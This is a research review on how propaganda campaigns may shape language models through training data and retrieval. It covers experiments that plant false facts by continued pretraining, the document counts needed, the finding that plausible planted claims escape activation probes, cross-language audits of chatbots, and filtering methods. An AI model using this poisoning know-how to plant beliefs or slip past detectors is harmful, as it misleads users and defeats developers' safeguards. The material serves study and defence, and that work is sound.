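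A campaign's claims are probably easier for a model to learn when they fit a common story. For example, training on many articles calling Ukrainians ungrateful would probably make a model better at predicting the claim that Ukrainian soldiers burned an effigy of Trump. A campaign that spread several incompatible accounts of the same event would lose some of this advantage.

True answers in arithmetic have an advantage over true political claims because a model can learn multiplication from some problems and apply it to others. No general rule would tell it whether a group of soldiers burned an effigy in the spring of 2024. However, a political falsehood often conflicts with many related facts, while the false rules in the experiment conflicted only with the correct solutions.

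Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by training models on an equal mix of real and altered Wikipedia paragraphs. When every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", models preferred the true paragraph in only 46–49% of pairs. Comparing pairs is fair here because each paragraph has one false version. The result suggests that consistent errors can keep models from preferring the truth outside arithmetic too, though swapped names are very different from propaganda.

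### Overwriting facts a model already has

Krestnikov's models started with no knowledge, whereas a campaign often contradicts something a model has already learned. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka took existing models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued pretraining them only on statements about 52 simple facts. The statements imitated news stories, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other kinds of text. Some statements were true and others were plausible but false, such as the claim that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck.

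False answers became more common as the share of false statements rose, but they exceeded 55% only when at least 90% of the statements were false. The abstract of *Layer of Truth* less precisely reports this rate for the whole range from 50% to 100% false statements. When half the statements were false, about 30% of answers were false and 25–35% typically matched neither version, so roughly a third to a half were still correct.

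The models mostly switched from one answer to another rather than becoming more uncertain. Their preferences often stayed the same for a long stretch of training and then flipped abruptly, so a test shortly before a flip could miss the change. Their preferences shifted more on common, concrete facts than on specialized ones.

Early in training, the models could defend their false answers with coherent explanations, for example that helium has four protons. Later they kept the false answers, but their explanations broke down into repeated fragments as the narrow training damaged their ability to write. The false answers carried over only partly to other languages. The models gave unclear answers more often when questioned in Russian than in English.

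### How deeply a model holds a planted fact

A model might repeat a false claim when asked about it directly but ignore it everywhere else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Believe It or Not* by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been trained as an assistant, on equal numbers of ordinary web pages and AI-written documents that treated a false claim as true. In one case, the documents stated that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F; the correct figure is 350°F.

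The researchers checked whether the fine-tuned model used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for a smart oven. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and they had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The fine-tuned model stuck to most of the planted claims, but often not to the least plausible ones. Giving a smaller reasoning model more time to think made little difference.

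False facts typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. This is far more than the 250 documents that are enough to plant a gibberish trigger. The main experiments used 40,000 documents for each fact.

Plausible claims were easier to plant, such as the false claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. A far less plausible claim was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated it. The probability the original model gave a false claim predicted fairly well how firmly the claim would take hold. Political campaigns usually make plausible claims, so these are probably closer to the golf example than to the gravity one.

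Slocum and colleagues also used classifiers to try to distinguish planted falsehoods from true statements based on a smaller model's internal activity. The classifiers identified most of the falsehoods but failed on the most plausible ones, so even inspecting a model's internals may not reveal a false claim chosen to be plausible.

When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them more alike, the model's answers to direct questions changed little, but it applied the planted false fact less in related tasks. A network that copies one article thousands of times would therefore probably have a shallower effect than one that uses a language model to write thousands of different articles, even if no copies were removed from the training data.

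These numbers do not show how many articles a real campaign would need. Half of the training documents supported a single claim, and the researchers revised them to support it clearly and consistently. In pretraining, 10,000 documents would compete with everything else in the corpus on the same subject.

### False answers and the decisions that follow

A planted falsehood matters more if it affects how a model uses a fact. Tian and Rizoiu, in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, measured this with a guessing game about capital cities. They continued training eight models, ranging from 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and trained matching copies on the true statements.

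In the game, a simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four of the cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. By design, one wrong answer can't change the result. To make the program choose Berlin over Paris, the model has to give the answer that fits Berlin on at least two or three of the four questions that separate the two cities.

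The table shows four of the eight models, each trained with 1,000 extra statements per altered capital. "Direct" is how often the model preferred the planted capital when completing a sentence.

| Model | Direct, false training | Planted capital chosen in game, true → false training | Game accuracy, true → false training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
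| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

Across all eight models, 95.8–100% of direct answers were false, but the planted capital's share of choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The program tolerates a wrong answer, which explains some of the gap. But even on a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model's answer matched the false one on only 42% of boards, compared with 27–29% after truthful training. The direct test resembled the training sentences, so the models may have learned to complete those sentences more thoroughly than they learned the false fact.

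The share of choices that went to the planted capital understates the damage, because many of the additional wrong choices were other cities. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it chose the planted capital only 10 points more often. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the card that best fits all of them may be a third city's.

The false statements could also affect a model's choices when its direct answer was correct. In runs with half as many false statements, the smallest model's direct answer still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice switched from the true capital to the planted one.

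Leaving out the false statements did not undo their effect. After 2,048 more updates that did not mention the affected countries, answers beginning with the planted city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the correct facts worked better, but the outcome depended on how the falsehoods had entered the data. Where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but got only 10.8% of games right. Guessing would have scored 12.5%, and models trained only on true statements scored 88.4%.

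The corrected models hardly ever chose the planted capital, and their yes-or-no answers were close to random, so the problem looks more like lost ability than a lingering false belief. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, game accuracy after correction was 82.7%. That mixture is more like a real corpus, because a campaign adds text to the web without deleting anyone else's.

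These were very high doses. In the runs on the two smallest Qwen models, false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens at the highest dose and outnumbered true statements about the same capitals by roughly two to one.

### What remained of the bushfire story

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts stated that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, including cautions, and police had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

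The researchers trained copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 256,000 tokens. In one version, 100 passages from the misleading posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. Other versions contained corrected posts or neutral text in the same positions. The researchers then asked three copies of each version 12 questions about the fires, for a total of 36 answers per version.

In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the misleading posts claimed that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 answers after training on corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to the 10 questions, out of 12, that didn't mention arson. The claim was most common in responses to requests for a public briefing, appearing in 7 of 9. However, results varied widely between the three copies trained on the misleading posts, which made the claim in 2, 5 and 8 of their 12 answers.

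Only seven of the 15 false answers repeated the original figure of 183 arrests. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half. Tian and Rizoiu rewrote the posts with each combination of number and wording to find out which part the model had learned the story from.

| Number in the posts | Wording | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
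| 24 | Alleged charges | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | Arson arrests | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | Alleged charges | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | Arson arrests | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The model learned the story from the wording, regardless of the number. Correcting "183 arrested for arson" to "24 arrested for arson" would have fixed the figure but left the main falsehood in place.

The model gave the exact number less often as training went on. When the researchers asked how many people were charged with deliberately lighting fires, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48. Most of these changed to 133, still far above 24. The researchers also checked whether each reply would put the count above 50 or 100, as a decision rule might, and wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96.

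That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on neutral text also often answered 133 and were wrong in 68 of 96 cases. No model in any version gave 24 at the end of training. The arrest claims are better evidence of learning from the posts because they were rare in models trained without the posts, but they come from one story and one small model. Adding an explanation of the legal categories to the prompt removed the arrest claim from all 12 answers tested, which suggests that good retrieved text can override what a model learned in training.

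### Whether models learn to discount unreliable sources

A model would be harder to mislead if it learned less from sources that are often wrong. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that this can happen in principle. They fine-tuned a model on statements that assigned invented names to famous people and on questions and answers about the same people. One random string marked statements consistent with the answers, and another marked inconsistent ones.

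The researchers then trained the model on new statements without any questions or answers. The model made more use of those with the reliable label, even though nothing in the new data showed which were true. The effect was small, became noticeable only in models with at least about a billion parameters, and grew as the labels became more reliable. In one test, statements with a new label had more influence than those with the reliable one.

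Web text seldom has such clear labels, but its style can provide a clue. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on invented biographies in which a newspaper-style text and a social media-style text gave different facts about the same person. Llama 2 preferred the newspaper version in 60.7% of tests, where 50% would mean no preference, and another model did so in 77.3%. Correct spelling also made a text more likely to be preferred.

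This preference might reduce the influence of crude bot posts, but it would help state media and networks of fake news sites. It also seems to depend on which kind of text agrees with the majority. The models in the same study normally preferred newspaper style to the style of novels, but the preference reversed when Li and colleagues added training data in which other texts usually supported the novels. A large enough campaign could therefore produce the agreement that makes its sources look reliable.

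Slocum and colleagues found little sign that a source's name or reputation affects what models learn. Models learned the planted facts equally well whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none at all, although replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests. How clearly and consistently the documents supported the claim mattered more. But their documents all agreed with one another, while Li and colleagues tested two conflicting kinds of text on equal terms, which makes a slight preference easier to detect.

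Developers could show a model where each page came from by putting its web address before the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that this mainly helps a model group documents by source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched one trained on 100 billion without addresses, and adding quality scores made no noticeable difference. But learning faster does not necessarily make a model more sceptical, and an address would be misleading when an unrelated site copies a state broadcaster's article.

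Models are not very good at ignoring unreliable sources, even when the sources are labeled. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave four chatbot models a passage from a reliable source and one from Reddit, with instructions to ignore the unreliable one. The Reddit text still influenced between 57% and 87% of their summaries. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models prefer more credible sources when two passages in a prompt conflict, but that repeating the less credible claim can weaken this preference. Both papers tested text in the prompt, so their results are more relevant to retrieval than to pretraining.

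### Low-quality posts and loss of ability

Social media text might also make a model less capable without teaching it any particular falsehood. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four models on about 1.2 million tokens of Twitter posts, then briefly post-trained them. The "junk" posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts and replies. The comparison posts were longer than 100 tokens and had no likes, reposts or replies.

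As the share of junk in its training data rose from 0% to 100%, Llama 3 8B's score on a set of school science questions fell from 72.1 to 57.2, and its score on finding the most common words in a long text fell from 83.7 to 52.3. A 20% share did little harm, with scores of 71.2 and 83.3.

Most of the errors on the science questions came from answers that skipped some or all of the reasoning. A model that trains on very short posts may learn to write short answers. When a stronger model pointed out what was missing, the damaged model's answers improved. Retraining on 50,000 example conversations also helped, but the best result was still 17 points below a model that had never trained on the tweets. Popular posts did more harm than unpopular ones even when the researchers ignored length, so length was not the only cause.

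These experiments provide little evidence about coordinated content. The junk posts were popular, while posts from many bot networks get hardly any likes or replies. Xing and colleagues measured reasoning, reading of long texts, safety and answers to personality questionnaires, but did not test whether the models had come to favour particular claims in the posts.

Tian and Rizoiu's capitals experiment shows that training on false claims can change a model's beliefs with little more loss of ability than training on true ones. A model with 9 billion parameters scored 4.4 points lower on a broad knowledge test after training on false capitals, but training on the true capitals lowered its score almost as much. The 0.3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

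## Whether the influence shows in chatbots' answers

Nobody outside the AI companies can retrain a commercial model without state media and compare it with the original, so researchers have relied on indirect tests. Some researchers compare a model's answers to the same political questions in different languages. Others ask chatbots about false claims from a particular campaign and count how often the answers repeat them. The language comparisons are better evidence about training, because the false-claim tests mostly measure retrieval.

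### Adding government scripts to a small model

Waight and colleagues first tested whether Chinese state text can change a model's answers. They used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model with 13 billion parameters whose training data contained very little Chinese. They continued pretraining copies of it, each on up to 64,000 documents of one kind. One copy got newspaper articles that the government had scripted. Another got unscripted articles from the state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. The last got ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX. All the copies then received the same post-training in English.

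The researchers used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of the original model, which had received only the post-training. The copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time. The unscripted news and the web pages also made answers more favourable, but to a lesser degree. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, as did the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country".

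The scripted and unscripted articles cover similar events in the same language, so the difference in their effects probably comes from the scripts' wording and slant. But ordinary web pages had some effect too, so almost any Chinese text produces part of the shift.

The 80% measures how consistently the answers shifted, not how far, so a model whose answers were all very slightly warmer could win every comparison. The training also differed from a commercial run, because each copy's training ended with only one kind of text, and the last text tends to influence a model's weights the most. Waight and colleagues got similar results with Llama 3.1, but say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

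The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread mainly to languages that share written characters with it, such as Japanese. This suggested a test for commercial models. If they have learned from Chinese state media, they should answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. The test would miss some of the influence, because the extra training also changed the model's English answers.

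### The same questions in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues ran this test on GPT-3.5 in November 2023. They asked 70 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in both languages. They then translated the answers so that nine research assistants saw both in one language and could not tell which came from the Chinese question. The assistants chose the answer that reflected better on its subject. On average, 75.3% of them chose the answer to the Chinese question. For 191 questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing.

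The researchers then had language models judge more chatbots' answers to 828 questions about six countries. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Answers about the United States and the United Kingdom showed no clear pattern. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

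Researchers had written these questions, so Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with questions from real users. They took 822 from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

In a sample of Chinese political requests to ChatGPT from WildChat, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and 30% were for information or opinions. A slanted essay could reach people who never used the chatbot, although the study did not track what users did with the text.

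### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the media causes the difference, the same difference should appear in other countries where the press is not free. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language, so that one government's media policy would affect most of the text in that language. They include Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Iceland. Russia is not among them, so the results do not directly measure the influence of Russian media.

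The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet roughly 134 questions per country, once in English and once in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the English one. For countries with the freest media, the answers differed little between the two languages or were slightly more critical in the national language.

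The researchers later repeated the language comparisons on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (listed on their companion page, *Cross-National Audit*). Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Good Authority shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5 alone. Every newer model was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

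The replication fixed a weakness in the original country comparison, in which GPT-4o judged the answers of OpenAI's models, including its own, and Claude Opus did the same for Anthropic's. For the newer models, *Model Audit* describes a panel of six judges from several companies, which saw the answers in random order. Because the old and new results agree, the pattern is less likely to have come from one judge's preferences.

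### Other explanations for the language gap

Retrieval probably did not cause the original results, because GPT-3.5 and the Claude 3 models did not search the web. A general tendency to write more warmly in Chinese is also an unlikely cause, since answers about other subjects did not differ. Waight and colleagues made a similar check in the 37-country study by asking about the United States and China in each national language, and they found the pattern only in answers to questions about the speakers' own country.

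That check doesn't rule out the ordinary views of a language's speakers as an explanation. If a country's people approve of their government, the text they write will favour it without any script, and a model trained on that text would be more favourable to that country only. The experiment with Llama shows that training on scripts has an additional effect, but not how much of the gap in commercial models the scripts explain.

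Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. He asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. For each language, he subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a score between −100 and 100. The score was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin, so the models leaned towards Ukraine in all three languages, most strongly in Ukrainian.

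Chupilkin matched the languages to countries and compared the results with opinion polls. Across 35 countries, answers tended to lean more towards Russia where the public viewed Russia more favourably, with a correlation of 0.57. A model would produce this pattern if it had learned from what people write, or if it had learned from state media that also shaped public opinion. Chupilkin suggests information warfare as a possible cause but did not trace any claims through training data.

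The differences may also partly reflect how well the models handle each language. The weakest lean towards Ukraine, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. If a model handles a language poorly and gives every statement a middling score, its balance moves towards zero, which looks like a shift towards Russia.

Censorship is another possible cause. Suppose a model's training data contains 60 favourable pages about a leader and 40 critical ones. If the government adds 60 scripted favourable pages, 120 of 160 pages are favourable, or 75%. If it instead deletes 20 of the critical pages, 60 of the remaining 80 are favourable, again 75%. A model that learned only from the proportions would answer the same way in both cases.

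Waight and colleagues count censorship as part of state media control, so an effect from censorship is compatible with their main conclusion. But censorship matters for the narrower claim that coordinated text is responsible. The Llama experiment shows that adding coordinated text can be enough to change a model's answers, but none of the studies restored censored text to measure how much its absence contributes. The press freedom scores reflect both censorship and coordinated text.

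Companies may also post-train their models more thoroughly in English, making English answers more balanced while answers in other languages stay closer to the pretraining data. This can't explain the differences in the Llama experiment, where every copy had the same post-training. The controls for commercial models are less direct, but the 37-country pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish as the comparison language, and it held for three of the four models when they used Chinese. Thin post-training in languages with few speakers can't explain the pattern by itself either, since Icelandic and Estonian also have few speakers but are the languages of countries with a free press.

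Chinese models give some idea of how direct control affects answers. DeepSeek-R1, which is subject to Chinese regulations, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions in both languages. *Cross-Model Audit* compared nine newer models within each language and ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most favourable to China in both. The American models' lean is more specific to the Chinese language, as it would be if it came from Chinese training text.

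Still, training after the original pretraining can change answers in unexpected ways. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) asked four open-weight models derived from Google's Gemma 3 about ten disputed wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The model adapted for Ukrainian users was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when asked in Russian, while the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly. Someone guessing from these answers what those two models had trained on would have got them the wrong way round.

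The evidence is therefore fairly strong that a country's media environment affects what models write in its language, but much weaker on how much of this effect comes from scripts rather than censorship or sincere writing.

### Two audits of the Pravda network's claims

The audits of the Pravda network test chatbots on particular false claims rather than for a general slant. In NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, the ten chatbots repeated the network's claims in about 33% of answers. Seven of them cited Pravda articles directly, according to Nukta's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn*.

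On 22 April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

The two audits used different questions. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their questions from NewsGuard's report. Three others were about well-known claims that major media had debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past chatbots' safety filters.

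But the choice of questions doesn't fully explain the gap. The five NewsGuard questions produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those five questions, their rate would have been 13%, well below NewsGuard's 33%. The remaining difference could come from NewsGuard's other questions, its six or more additional chatbots, changes to the chatbots between the two tests, or how the answers were coded.

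Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, which would make its figure too high. Their own coding was lenient in the other direction, because it counted an answer as supporting disinformation only if the answer confirmed the claim. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without confirming the claim, about a third presented its articles as one side of "conflicting reports", which could leave a reader thinking an invented story might be true.

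Their audit is easier to check than NewsGuard's because they published their questions, method and data, whereas NewsGuard released neither its full set of questions nor its coding scheme. But their 416 answers are weaker evidence than 416 independent answers would be, because they come from only 13 questions. When a question was repeated, the answers from three of the four chatbots differed in just 3–4% of comparisons, so the repeats added little information.

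### How data voids work

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids. Reputable outlets seldom report that something did not happen, so when someone asks about an obscure claim, the best search results may all come from sites that promote it. The model then either repeats the claim or warns that the claim is unconfirmed.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), gives an example. In July 2026 Russia's defence ministry announced that its troops had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, the troops had not taken it, and only Russian state-aligned sites covered the claim. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the village, the French model Mistral Large gave eight answers that ranged from a plain yes to saying that there was no evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to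 the ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

Alyukov and colleagues found no Pravda citations in the 96 answers about well-known claims, 14 in the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 in the 160 answers to their own obscure questions. They base their explanation on this pattern, arguing that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions.

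The concentration of these claims on narrow topics is weaker evidence of retrieval than it appears from the numbers. A claim that a model learned in training would also surface first on narrow topics, because few other pages in the corpus contradict it there. The stronger reason to suspect retrieval is that the chatbots linked to the pages.

Data voids also explain the citations better than they explain the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, supporting false claims in 13.5% of its responses, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Seventeen of the 21 false answers did not rely on a Pravda link. Gemini may have learned those claims in training, found them on other sites, or agreed with the question. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out invented answers, though they think it unlikely that several chatbots would invent the same thing.

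### A test that could separate training from retrieval

Neither audit shows whether a false answer came from training or retrieval, because the chatbots they tested could search the web. Switching off search would help, but it wouldn't stop a model from agreeing with leading questions.

A better test would also use dates and invented claims. Researchers would collect many false claims from a campaign, some published before the model's training data ends and some after. For each one they would write a similar false claim that nobody has ever published. With search switched off, let $r$ be the share of the campaign's claims that the model affirms and $c$ the share of the invented ones. The effect of training is roughly

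$$(r_{\text{before}} - c_{\text{before}}) - (r_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{after}}).$$

Suppose the model affirms 12% of the claims the campaign made before the model's training cutoff and 6% of the invented claims matched to them, a difference of 6 percentage points. For claims the campaign made after the cutoff, the rates are 8% and 7%, a difference of 1 point. The estimate is 6 − 1 = 5 percentage points. Subtracting the rate for invented claims removes the model's general tendency to agree with plausible falsehoods. The model can't have trained on the newer claims, so subtracting their difference removes anything else that makes it more likely to affirm the campaign's claims than invented ones.

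The researchers would then turn on search and ask about the newer claims again. If the model now affirmed 20% of them instead of 8%, retrieval would account for the extra 12 percentage points.

This would show that the model had learned the claims, but not where it learned them. Pravda mostly copies other outlets, so a model could have learned the same claims from RT. To attribute the effect to Pravda, researchers would need claims that appeared only on its sites, or a model whose training corpus is public and searchable.

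GDI tested the role of retrieval more simply, by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches and comparing 34 pairs of answers. The list reduced the number of searches that returned at least one of the sites from 30 of 34 to one. Yet Claude agreed with the claims about as often either way (10 and 13 of 34 answers). GDI notes that the numbers are too small to show a difference. Even a larger test with this result would not prove that the claims came from training, because other sites could have supplied them. Recent claims such as the one about Volnoye almost certainly did not come from training, since GDI asked about it only weeks after the announcement.

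### Citations, repeated claims and beliefs

Later audits have reported figures from under 10% to about 70%, partly because they count different things. ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages and counted citations of Russian state sources. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, counted citations of state-aligned media from any country.

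According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the British think tank Demos counted how often five models supported claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organization founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. GDI counted how often Claude and Mistral repeated Kremlin-aligned claims on topics it had identified as data voids. In the largest audit, Greene and Shapiro put 6,000 questions about Ukraine to five models (*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, 2026).

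| Audit | Scale | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| NewsGuard | 10 chatbots | Answers repeating a Pravda claim | about 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 answers | Answers supporting a false claim | 5% |
| ISD | 4 chatbots | Answers citing Russian state sources | almost 20% |
| FDD | About 180 questions, 3 chatbots | Answers citing any state-aligned outlet | 57% |
| Demos | 3,000 answers | Answers supporting or amplifying a claim | about 17% |
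| GDI | 256 answers | Answers repeating a claim, with or without a warning | about 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 answers | Answers in line with a Kremlin narrative | under 10% |

The ISD and FDD figures count the sources chatbots cite, and don't show whether the chatbots accept those sources' claims. A chatbot can cite a Russian state agency to report what the Russian government says, or to debunk it. One of FDD's questions was about China's position on the war in Ukraine. The Chinese foreign ministry is an appropriate source for that, but its website is on FDD's list of state-aligned media.

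FDD's 57% also depends heavily on how it classified Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, which the chatbots cited for 52% of questions. FDD counts it as state-aligned because of its funding, its ties to the ruling family and Qatar's lack of press freedom. Russian outlets were much less common, with the Pravda network and the state agency TASS appearing in answers to 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine.

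All of FDD's questions ended with the instruction "Cite your sources", which encourages chatbots to search. FDD nevertheless attributes the result partly to what AI companies train on. It also notes that many Western newspapers block AI crawlers or charge for access, while state media are usually free, and this explanation fits the evidence better. Citation counts can also miss the influence of training entirely. During the study, for example, Claude began to give "training data" or "general knowledge" as the source of some answers.

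FDD also found that the models cited Pravda about a fifth as often through the interface for software developers as through the ordinary chat interface. It could not explain the gap. Large automated audits that use developer interfaces may therefore understate how often users see Pravda citations.

Some audits measure whether chatbots give access to banned outlets. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users content from Russian state media under EU sanctions. This bears on whether companies comply with the sanctions, but a chatbot can pass on an RT article without presenting its claims as true.

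The GDI and Demos audits come closer to measuring whether chatbots endorse claims. The 70% of answers that GDI counted as repeating a claim include those that attributed the claim or cautioned against it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's. In the Demos study, a further 31% of answers used the propaganda organization's narratives without attribution, and 52% refuted them. Demos attributes the problem to false material that chatbots find when they search.

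Greene and Shapiro generated their questions automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives even when the questions came from the propaganda, and the rate was lower for the news questions. When models presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. No model did best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin-linked sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

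The choice of questions probably matters more than the size of the audit. Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small, but a small sample makes an estimate less certain, not necessarily too high. GDI deliberately looked for topics that only Kremlin-aligned sites covered, and a test with thousands of such questions might still find a rate near 70%. Greene and Shapiro's result is a better guide to what people asking about the war will usually read, and GDI's to what they will read if they ask about a village that no independent reporter has written about.

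## Filtering coordinated text out of a corpus

Standard cleaning doesn't include a check for coordination, so a developer who wants to keep campaign text out of a corpus has to add one. Most of the available methods work only if someone has already identified the campaign. The others tend to remove a lot of honest text as well.

### Blocklists

A blocklist requires the least computation of any method, since the developer can apply it before any other processing. It suits a network like Pravda, whose sites contain little except copied material and whose addresses researchers have published. Someone has to update the list regularly, though, because the operators keep moving their sites.

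A domain blocklist misses campaign text on unlisted sites. Only 12% of the CulturaX documents that matched Chinese state-coordinated text were on known government or news domains, so blocking those domains would have left most of the matches in place. Domain lists are even less useful for social media. *The Tag is the Signal* (2026) describes a collection of 9.4 million Telegram messages. Only 4.6% of them linked to a site rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, a database of news outlets, and four-fifths had no link at all.

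DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl to keep harmful material from reaching the next generation of models. Smaller developers would benefit most, because they are more likely to rely on public archives and less likely to have strict filters of their own. But researchers also use Common Crawl to study propaganda, so sharing a list of suspect pages would be better than deleting them.

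### A test on search results

Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, compared a blocklist with classifiers that read the text. In January 2024 they queried four search engines in nine languages about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives. Some queries used the wording of propaganda, such as "Western sanctions are ruining Europe's economy", and others were neutral. Trained coders read 2,183 of the resulting pages in English translation and judged that 388 (18%) supported the narrative in question.

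The researchers scored each method by its F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged documents that really support a narrative. Recall, $R$, is the share of supporting documents that the method flags. F1 is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which is high only if both are high. Flagging every document would give a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.18, for an F1 of 0.30. The best language model, GPT-5.4, had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.70, for an F1 of 0.73.

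The last column of the table is the share of the other 1,795 documents that each method wrongly flagged, calculated from its precision and recall. GPT-5.4 read the pages in their original languages, and the other models in the table read English translations.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocklist | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 10% |
| XLM-R, a trained classifier | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 19% |
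| SetFit, a trained classifier | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 5% |

The blocklist missed 251 of the 388 supporting documents. It found 69% of those in Russian but only 4% of those in German. The trained classifiers had few training examples, since the 388 documents were spread over nine languages. They were also given only the first 512 tokens of each page, but this mattered less. When Tonneau and colleagues limited two other language models to the same length, the models' F1 fell by no more than 0.03.

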